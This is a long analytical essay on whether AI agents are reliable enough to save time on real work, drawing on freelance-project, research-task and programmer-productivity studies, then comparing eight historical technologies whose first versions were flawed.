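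The rate of change is a better guide still, and users can measure it by giving the same tasks to successive models. If the success rate rises from 10% to 30% in six months, the odds of success have nearly quadrupled. Two more such increases in the odds would raise the success rate to 62% and then 86%. Measuring this takes a fair number of tasks. With only 20, the change would be from two successes to six, which could easily be chance. If two or three new models in a row make the same mistake equally often, general progress probably won't remove it.

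An error is also more likely to be fixed soon if a computer can catch it. When a program fails its tests, the user finds out at once and can have the model try again, and developers can use the same tests in training. An essay might look more finished than the program, but an invented quotation in it may go unnoticed.

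## How reliable AI systems are on real work

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test or a mathematics problem, but clients and colleagues judge work by whether it is good enough to use. Several studies of freelance projects, AI research and programming from 2025 and 2026 either applied that standard to AI's work or timed people working with and without AI.

### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from online freelance platforms. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed and the professional's finished version. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost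 $200, though some took over 100 hours.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 managed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The most common problem was poor quality, found in 46% of submissions. About 36% of submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

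Thirteen months later, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it reported a score of 41.3% on the index for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success had risen 27-fold since the first results, doubling about every 2.7 months. At that rate the best score would pass 80% by the middle of 2027. But two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, especially when the first depends on six projects.

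Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare pairs of AI submissions and say which was closer to acceptable. Newer models generally beat older ones, even when almost every submission was still failing. In this case, unacceptable work improved before a large rise in acceptable work.

### The threshold for a freelance project

The simple threshold of usefulness is the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. The judges took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a project was acceptable. For the median project of 11.5 hours, that gives a threshold of 1.7%, which Manus had passed in 2025. Using Manus would have saved an average of about six minutes per project, while a success rate of 41.3% would save about four and a half hours.

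These figures are too favourable to AI. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper jobs. The judges could also compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have. The table shows how the threshold for an 11.5-hour project changes under less generous assumptions.

| Assumptions | Threshold |
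|---|---|
| Checking takes 11.4 minutes and catches every failure | 1.7% |
| Checking takes 2 hours and catches every failure | 17% |
| Checking takes 2 hours and misses a fifth of failures, each of which costs 40 hours | 45% |

Under the second set of assumptions, all the agents from 2025 fall far short of the threshold, the two models at 21% are just past it, and Claude Fable 5.2 is well past it. Under the third, even Claude Fable 5.2 falls slightly short. If each AI attempt cost $20, a tenth of the median project's price, the first two thresholds would each rise by ten percentage points.

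The calculation assumes that the client throws away every failed attempt. That makes sense for a corrupt file, but a professional might make an incomplete floor plan acceptable in an hour or two. AI could then save time at a lower success rate than the table suggests.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents succeed without human help on tasks given by the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

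METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the agents' time horizons from these two rates, if the tasks are treated as taking three and six hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

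The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 30 minutes.

Success also depends on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing code for running models and serving them to users. This gap is much larger than the one between shorter and longer tasks. A researcher who knew only the average would underestimate how reliable agents are at monitoring and overestimate how well they write this kind of code.

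OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and chose more suitable tasks, and fall if they came to trust agents and tried harder ones.

According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks, failed at 40 and had an unclear result on 20, such a chart would show 50% success, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

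However, counting only unaided successes understates how useful the agents are. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed a person to intervene at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The total number of successes was therefore more than twice the number the agents achieved unaided. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a working day.

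### Whether programmers save time

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI saves time by timing 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers worked on projects they knew well, which averaged more than ten years old and over a million lines of code.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of how much AI helps. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep coding agents. But the question was hypothetical, and people can value a tool highly while misjudging how much time it saves.

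METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time AI seemed to help. METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers returning from the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for new recruits.

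The true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Any task they submitted might have to be done without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total time by 25%, but if the developer submitted only the other five tasks, the experiment would find no benefit.

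Another difficulty, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and each finishes a task, timing the tasks separately gives three hours of work, although the developer spent only one. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. But in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, it called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

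The experiments indicate that in early 2025, AI was not yet useful to experienced developers working on large programs they knew well. A year later it probably was, but nobody knows how useful. The first result doesn't show that AI was useless for other programming at the time, because developers who know a project well need help least, and an old program of a million lines has many conventions that an agent can't easily learn from a few files.

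### Code that passes its tests

Another METR study, from March 2026, helps explain how agents could do well on programming benchmarks without saving developers much time. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves a problem if its code change passes automated tests. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review changes that had passed, and they would have rejected about half.

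Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of problems and maintainers reject half of the changes that pass. Only 35% of its changes are then usable. The tests miss 35 of the 65 failures in every 100 changes, so the share of undetected failures in the threshold formula would be 54%, compared with a fifth in the freelance example.

A maintainer can catch most of the remaining failures by reading the code, but the benchmark doesn't count that time. A change can fix the reported bug and still be hard to maintain, or break something that the tests don't cover. The agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally can, so their success rate after revisions could be higher than 35%. However, the maintainer would have to review each revision.

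Automated tests are very good at showing that a program fails, but less good at showing that a change is ready to use. This complicates the argument that, because computers can check code, AI is close to dependable in programming.

### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

Naam compared benchmark forecasts with work inside companies, using the data from OpenAI and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80% success, then divided them by each company's internal horizon. The resulting ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

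Another of Naam's comparisons uses the most capable models available on 1 September. Their index scores imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the workplace horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 17 minutes in the rough calculation above. The ratio quadruples between the two comparisons, so dividing a benchmark horizon by 33 does not reliably give the horizon on real work.

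Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to mark each result as a success or failure, so benchmarks favour tidy, well-defined tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that METR's original tasks came from only three collections, so success on them may not carry over to other work. That would help explain why people still do so many ten-minute jobs, such as writing emails.

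One of the three objections Naam responds to in the essay is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Converting its scores into hours adds uncertainty, but a large gap remains without the index. METR's own estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours at 50% success, 17 times the roughly 2 hours 21 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply at the same success rate.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. A lead for Anthropic could mean, at most, that the best AI does better at real work than OpenAI's and Google's data suggest. It wouldn't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's workplace results with the index scores of matching models.

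The third objection is that some workplace tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to analyse data that no longer exists, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Impossible tasks greatly lower an 80% horizon, because an agent has to succeed at almost all the others to reach 80% overall. If 30% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, agents' success rates on the rest in October would have been 66% and 50%, and the estimated 80% horizon would rise from 17 minutes to about 82. The gap would be considerably smaller, but 26.7 hours is still about 20 times as long.

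A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time may explain more. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, the same job would have a longer time on METR's scale. If newcomers took five times as long, the 17-fold gap at 50% success would shrink to about 3.4-fold. OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if nobody intervenes, but a researcher may step in to change the plan or save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

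Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an employer can leave an agent alone for 27 hours, but the exact ratios are much less reliable. Whether the gap is widening also depends on the success rate chosen. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rough estimates from March to October support this finding at the 80% success rate. At 50%, however, the workplace horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

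### Work on either side of the threshold

AI is already reliable enough to be useful for many small jobs whose results a person can judge in a minute or two. In 2025, some agents already matched professionals at separating vocals from music, making sound effects for a game, designing logos and coding interactive charts. AI is probably reliable enough to monitor training runs too. An agent with a 79% success rate saves time if checking its work takes less than 47 minutes for every hour the job would take by hand.

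Larger projects are near the threshold where using AI saves time, and which side they fall on depends on the user. A three-hour research task with a 46% success rate is worth giving to an agent if checking the result takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes and catches the failures. An expert may manage that easily, but someone who couldn't have done the task may take longer or miss the mistakes. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 would save time for a client who hires freelancers on an 11.5-hour project if failures were easy to spot, but might not if one in five got through and caused a week of extra work.

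Using AI to write code that serves models is harder to justify at 25% success, because checking must take less than 15 minutes per hour of work to save time, and a missed error could interrupt a service that many people use. AI is also not yet reliable enough to design new AI tests, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and other work with clients or a team from the Remote Labor Index, so it provides no evidence on whether AI is reliable enough for such work.

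## Eight technologies judged by their first versions

The early-flaws argument relies on historical examples in which important technologies had bad first versions and the people who dismissed them were wrong. In eight well-known cases, the wait for a version that people would regularly use ranged from about a year for the telephone to four decades for speech recognition. Supersonic passenger flight worked technically but failed as a business.

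### Powered flight

In 1896 an unmanned steam-powered model built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew for 90 seconds and covered more than half a mile. Two years later the US Army gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly launched the full-size machine from a houseboat on the Potomac River, and it fell straight into the water.

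Two days later a New York Times editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". The writer supposed that a bird might need ten thousand years to evolve wings from nothing, and guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a working machine. The sentence, which the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes in full, reads more like mockery than a forecast. After a second crash in December, another editorial advised Langley to stop: "Life is short, and he is capable of services to humanity incomparably greater". Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints the passage and dates it 10 December, a week before the Wright brothers flew.

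The newspaper was right about Langley's machine, though. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* points out that the machine could not fly until Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and barely flew even then. Langley had scaled up a model and given it a 52-horsepower engine. The Wrights needed only about 12 horsepower because they worked on control first. They spent three seasons flying gliders, learned to balance them by twisting the wings, and tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel.

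Even the Wrights misjudged how close they were to flying. Wilbur said in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season, that people would not fly for fifty years.

The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour. In 1908 a crash during US Army trials killed a passenger. The Army still bought an aeroplane from them in 1909, but few other customers would have accepted that risk.

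### The telephone

In May 1879 a committee of the House of Commons asked William Preece, electrician to the Post Office, whether the British public would widely adopt the telephone. "I think not," Preece replied, according to the transcript in Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009). He suspected that reports of the telephone's success in America were exaggerated, and said Britain needed it less than America did because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind".

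The question was outside the committee's main business, which was electric lighting, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records that in 1892 a minister told the Commons that Preece was "an expert of the highest standing". Preece's answer was more about the alternative to the telephone than about its faults. If a boy can carry a note across town for a few pence, a telephone has to be very good or very cheap to be worth having.

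In the first telephones, the speaker's voice had to generate the electric current by itself, so the sound was faint and people often had to shout. Thomas Edison's carbon transmitter, developed in 1877 and 1878, used the voice to vary a much stronger current from a battery. Exchanges then let each subscriber call any other, so every new subscriber made the service more valuable. The United States had about 31,000 telephones in 1879 and more than 1.3 million in 1900.

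Preece was wrong about the telephone in the long run, but he was nearly right about Britain for the twenty years after he gave evidence. London got its first exchange three months after his testimony, but in 1914 Britain had fewer than two telephones for every hundred people, against nearly ten in the United States. Preece's employer, the Post Office, was partly responsible. A court ruled in 1880 that its telegraph monopoly covered the telephone, and it then charged private telephone companies a tenth of their income.

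Western Union, the American telegraph company, probably never wrote the famous 1876 internal memo rejecting Alexander Graham Bell's telephone as an idiotic idea. Wondermark's *True Stuff* found no mention of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and no document containing its words before 1950. Chauncey Depew, who supposedly received it, was a railway lawyer and did not run Western Union.

The memo also doesn't fit what Western Union did. The company soon entered the telephone business itself, using Edison's transmitter, and Bell's company sued. They settled in 1879 with a contract that divided the telegraph and telephone markets between them. Hochfelder (2011) says in *Constructing an Industrial Divide* that historians typically treat this contract as the start of Western Union's decline. Even if giving up the telephone was a mistake, Western Union did it to settle a lawsuit, not because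 the sound quality was bad.

### Digital photography

Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975. It weighed eight pounds, took black-and-white pictures of 10,000 pixels (0.01 megapixels), and needed 23 seconds to record each one on a cassette tape and another 23 to read it back, according to History of Information's *Stephen Sasson of Eastman Kodak Invents the Digital Camera*. The user had to view the pictures on a television.

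No verdict from the time seems to survive, so the reactions people quote come from Sasson's memories. In an interview quoted by Snopes, he recalled colleagues asking why anyone would take pictures this way when nothing was wrong with ordinary photography. TechRadar's *How Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975* gives another version, in which executives couldn't see why anyone would look at photographs on a television screen, and both were fair questions about that camera.

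People at Kodak also kept asking when ordinary customers would be able to use the camera. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson describes calling the research laboratories to find out how many pixels it would take to match cheap 110 film. He says elsewhere that the answer was about two million, or 200 times as many as he had. That increase requires 7.6 doublings, which would take about 15 years if the number of pixels doubled every two years, as the number of components on a chip was then doing. Sasson estimated 15 to 20 years.

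Kodak's first digital camera for sale, the DCS-100, came out in 1991 with 1.3 megapixels, so pixel counts had doubled roughly every 2.2 years. It cost around £8,000 in Britain, and newspapers quickly adopted it, according to TechEBlog. They could afford the price and accept slightly worse pictures because photographers could send the pictures over a telephone line before the deadline. Two-megapixel cameras for ordinary buyers arrived around 1999, a few years after the end of Sasson's range, and in 2003 digital cameras outsold film cameras in the United States.

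Sasson could make a reasonable forecast because he knew the standard to reach and how fast the technology was improving. Light-sensitive chips got better and cheaper every year, and nobody had to find a different way of taking pictures. Kodak concluded in an internal study in 1981 that digital photography could replace film but that the company had about ten years to prepare. Kodak still depended heavily on film, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

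### Handwriting recognition

Apple's Newton MessagePad, a $699 pocket computer released in August 1993, was supposed to read its owner's normal handwriting. It matched each word against a built-in dictionary, so it tended to mistake words for other real words, with funny results. Within weeks, Garry Trudeau's comic strip *Doonesbury* showed the computer reading a character's handwritten "Catching on?" as "Egg freckles?"

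To improve the software, an Apple team led by Larry Yaeger trained a neural network to read hand-printed letters and combined it with a model of which letters and words tend to follow each other. The new version, released in 1996, was much better, but Apple discontinued the Newton in 1998.

Palm instead had users change their handwriting. Its Pilot, released in 1996 for $299, used an alphabet called Graffiti in which almost every letter was a single stroke. An A, for instance, had no crossbar. Users wrote the letters one on top of another in a small box, so the software never had to work out where one letter ended and the next began, which is among the hardest parts of reading joined-up writing.

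In a 1997 study, Scott MacKenzie and Shawn Zhang measured how quickly people learned Graffiti, the Palm Pilot's handwriting alphabet. Users entered 86% of letters correctly after studying a chart of the alphabet for a minute. After five minutes of practice they reached 97%, and they were just as accurate a week later. That improvement raises the chance of getting a five-letter word right from 47% to 86%. An earlier study by Mary LaLomia had found that 97% was about the lowest accuracy people would accept.

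Five minutes of practice by the user therefore solved a problem that Apple had not solved with years of programming. Palm sold about a million Pilots in 18 months.

Software eventually learned to read ordinary handwriting. In 2020 Google researchers reported that a newer kind of neural network made 20 to 40% fewer errors than their previous system in most languages, and the same year Apple let iPad users write by hand in any text box. By then most people were typing on touchscreens, so a technology people had mocked for its errors became good after it had lost most of its market.

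### Speech recognition

The first speech recogniser did its job better than the Newton did, though the job was much smaller. In 1952 three engineers at Bell Laboratories described a machine that recognised the digits from zero to nine. Once they had adjusted it to one person's voice, it was right 97 to 99% of the time. At 98% accuracy, it would get all seven digits of a telephone number right 87% of the time.

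Recognizing thousands of words, spoken by anyone and without pauses, was much harder than recognizing ten. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at the same laboratories, published a scathing letter comparing the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" and of going to the Moon. He complained mainly that the field had plenty of confident inventors and very few proper experiments.

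The method that eventually worked came from statistics. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write rules about speech and looked instead for the sequence of words W that was most probable given the sound A, which means the one with the highest value of

P(A | W) · P(W)

Speech recognition by computer can combine two factors, how likely a series of words is to produce the sound that was heard and how likely people are to say those words at all. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but the first is far more common. A computer can estimate both factors from recordings and text, so more data and faster machines reduced the errors.

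Researchers track progress in speech recognition with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011, Microsoft researchers reduced it from 27.4% to 18.5% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations by using a deep neural network to model the sounds of speech. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 5.9%, the same rate as professional transcribers.

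Speech recognition had narrow uses much earlier. In 1992 AT&T began using it to route calls that would otherwise have needed an operator. Callers had to say one of five things, such as "collect" or "calling card", and could still reach a person if the system made a mistake.

Dictation software went on sale in 1990 for $9,000, and users had to pause after every word. Programs that accepted continuous speech arrived in 1997 for a few hundred dollars. They impressed people in demonstrations but were slow in practice. When Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues tested three of them in 1999, new users copying a text managed 13.6 correct words a minute by voice and 32.5 with a keyboard.

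Whether dictation saved time depended on how long it took to fix mistakes. Typing took about 1.8 seconds per word. Speaking at 100 words a minute took 0.6 seconds per word, leaving 1.2 seconds per word for corrections. If each correction took 25 seconds, dictation saved time only when the error rate was below about 5%.

Phones have worse keyboards than computers, so dictation software did not have to be as good to be useful on them. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University and Baidu found that dictating English to a phone was about three times as fast as typing on it, including the time spent on corrections. By then dictation had spread to millions of phones, more than sixty years after the machine that recognised ten digits.

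### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen the sentences beforehand. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted in IBM's press release that computers might be translating several languages in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence".

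The output was fluent, but the program could not translate sentences its makers had not prepared for. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why more rules might not help. Someone who reads that a child found a toy box and that "the box was in the pen" knows the pen is an enclosure, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought no program could reliably choose the right meaning without an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and that nobody could supply that knowledge.

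American agencies had spent about $20 million on the research by 1966, when a committee called ALPAC, chaired by Pierce, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its best evidence came from the Georgetown project, which after eight years of work had still needed people to edit the computer's output. This took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Most American funding soon stopped.

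ALPAC was right about the prospects for polished translation, but some readers could use much rougher translations. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and a European research centre in Italy used the Georgetown system for about a decade from the mid-1960s to find out what Russian papers were about. In a later survey, about nine in ten of its users called the quality good or acceptable. They knew their subjects well enough to guess the meaning despite the errors, and most could not read the original. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French with few corrections, helped by the bulletins' small, repetitive vocabulary.

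General translation needed the method that had worked for speech. Around 1990, researchers from IBM's speech group applied the same two-part formula to translation, multiplying the probability of the French sentence given an English one by the probability of the English sentence. They trained it on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006 and said ten years later that more than 500 million people were using it.

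Google switched to neural networks for translation in late 2016. Human judges found an average of 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations of simple sentences than in the old system's. The switch happened 62 years after the Georgetown demonstration, and almost nothing in the new system came from Georgetown's.

### Self-driving cars

On 13 March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished. The best one went 7.4 miles before it left the road on a bend and got stuck on a bank. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), another stopped at a rock the size of a football, one got tangled in wire, one flipped over at its first sharp turn, and four got no farther than the start area.

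Two days later, MIT Technology Review reported the result under the headline *No Drivers. No Winners* (2004). Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) was harsher. DARPA called the event a success because it had attracted new people to the problem, which the agency had named as a goal before the race.

The 13 starting vehicles covered a total of about 29 miles, or 2.2 miles per failure. At that constant rate, the chance of one vehicle completing 142 miles would have been e^(−63), which is practically zero. But Vision Systems Design reported that five vehicles completed a 131.6-mile desert course in October 2005. Stanford University's car won in six hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles an hour, according to Watzman at Carnegie Mellon University, whose vehicles came second and third. The winner used its lasers to learn what safe ground nearby looked like, then searched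 its camera images for similar ground farther ahead.

After this, forecasters became too optimistic. Ford (2016) said it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial service in 2021. Its test fleet, which it called the largest of any carmaker, was then about to reach 30 cars. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year, and that did not happen either.

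The desert had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and a stuck vehicle hurt nobody. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September it was operating in 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

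Waymo's growth has been uneven. It was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November it was still reporting "over half a million", according to FutureSearch. Its California rides fell over the summer, while it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, then reached a record 1.53 million in September, up 50% in a year (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). From July to September, the cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles.

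The safety record is much better than the forecasts were. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% lower, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

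The company publishes these figures about itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require. The study behind the method, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared the cars with people driving the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. The injury figure for human drivers includes an upward adjustment, of uncertain size, for crashes not reported to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. There is also too little data on deaths, since American drivers in general would have been involved in only about three fatal crashes over that distance. None of these objections comes close to accounting for the more than fivefold difference in injury crashes.

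Waymo's cars still need help from remote staff, who assisted them 161,824 times in California from July to September. Hubbard puts the rate at about once every 200 miles, while an injury crash happens about once every 1.5 million miles. Waymo could start a driverless service before its cars could handle everything because a car that doesn't know what to do can usually stop and get help.

### Supersonic passenger flight

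Concorde, built by Britain and France, first flew in 1969 and carried passengers from 1976 at twice the speed of sound. It did its main job unusually well for a first version, crossing from London to New York in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time.

In 1963 President Kennedy called for the United States to build a "commercially successful supersonic transport" to compete with Concorde, and American officials later forecast a market for about 500 such aircraft by 1990. Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes. But Congress cancelled the American project in 1971, and in January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options. Pan Am objected that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-bodied jets. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French national airlines. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights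 before its airline withdrew it in 1978.

Concorde's high costs had largely physical causes. At cruising speed, a jumbo jet's wings gave about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, and Concorde's gave about 7. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust to stay up. Concorde also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per passenger at take-off, more than twice as much as a jumbo jet. Multiplying these two ratios gives roughly five times as much energy per passenger over the same distance. Concorde's engines were more efficient at high speed, but that made up for only part of the difference.

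Noise shrank the market further. A supersonic aircraft produces a sonic boom along its whole route, and in 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. That left Concorde with ocean crossings, many of which were beyond its range. Oil prices roughly quadrupled at the end of the same year.

No later model fixed these faults, because higher fuel prices and the small number of orders left no money for an improved version. Development was estimated at £150 million to £170 million in 1962 but had cost more than £1 billion by the mid-1970s, while prices in general roughly tripled. British Airways made an operating profit from Concorde in the 1980s and 1990s, but only because taxpayers had paid for the aircraft. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since.

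### What separated quick success from long delay

The table shows the time from each technology's first version to its first regular users, who in most cases adopted it long before the general public did.

| Technology | First version | First regular users | Wait | What dealt with the main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1903: fell into a river | US Army, 1909 | 6 years | New method of control |
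| Telephone | 1876: faint speech | Businesses, 1877 | 1 year | Better transmitter, then exchanges |
| Digital photography | 1975: 0.01 megapixels | Newspapers, 1991 | 16 years | Steady improvement of chips |
| Handwriting recognition | 1993: absurd misreadings | Pilot owners, 1996 | 3 years | Simpler alphabet |
| Speech recognition | 1952: ten digits | Telephone callers, 1992 | 40 years | Statistics, then neural networks |
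| Machine translation | 1954: 250 words | Scientists, mid-1960s | 10 years | Statistics, then neural networks |
| Self-driving cars | 2004: 7.4 of 142 miles | Phoenix passengers, 2020 | 16 years | Machine learning and remote help |
| Supersonic flight | 1969: fast but costly | Wealthy passengers, 1976 | 7 years | Nothing |

Eight famous cases cannot show how often flawed technologies succeed, but they suggest why some took much longer than others to become useful. One reason is that some needed a new method. Digital cameras improved for decades with much the same kind of chip, so an engineer in 1975 could have extended a trend and got the date roughly right. Nobody could have done this for machine translation in 1954, because adding rules did not lead to good translation and the method that eventually did had not been invented.

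Steady, measurable gains are useful mainly for telling these situations apart. Sasson had a pixel count and a target, and speech researchers had word error rates, which fell for years before dictation was worth using. Dostert had one impressive demonstration but no measure of how the program did on sentences its makers hadn't chosen. Ford also gave its date without publishing a measure of how far its cars were from driving themselves.

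The first users' tolerance for error mattered at least as much as the quality of the machine. Scientists could guess the meaning of a mistranslated word, but a driving error can injure passengers and pedestrians. Human drivers set a high standard, with about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. The desert vehicles of 2004 failed every 2.2 miles. Getting stuck is a much milder failure than injuring someone, but going from 2.2 miles to 265,000 would take about 17 doublings.

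Cost decided the supersonic case and delayed others. At £8,000, the first digital camera on sale was worth buying for a newspaper but not for a family. A new technology also has to compete on price with the existing way of doing the job, which can be very cheap, as Preece's errand boys were.

In several cases, people made a flawed technology useful by giving it an easier job. Palm had users write in a modified alphabet, the Canadian system translated only weather bulletins, AT&T's system recognized only five phrases, and Waymo started in sunny suburbs with wide roads. All four products were useful well before the general problem was solved, but their success was little help in predicting when that would happen. General translation came almost thirty years after the weather bulletins.

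## What the historical record can and cannot prove

AI's serious flaws today do not show that it will succeed, because almost all failed technologies also began with serious flaws. The early-flaws argument is based on successful technologies that once had such flaws, but checking it also requires knowing how many failed technologies began the same way.

### One hundred invented technologies

Suppose 100 new technologies appear, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. Nearly all have flawed first versions, and some improve rapidly in their first few years.

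| Group | Succeeded | Failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flawed first version | 19 | 78 | 19.6% |
| Flawed first version, then rapid improvement | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Of the 97 technologies with flawed first versions, only 19 succeeded, which is slightly less than the rate for all 100. Someone who studies only the successes will find that 95% of them had flawed first versions, but this doesn't show how likely a technology with a flawed first version is to succeed.

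Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | success) / P(evidence | failure)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For a flawed first version it is 0.95/0.975, or 0.97, so the odds of success hardly change. The figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 in any set of technologies where nearly all first versions are flawed.

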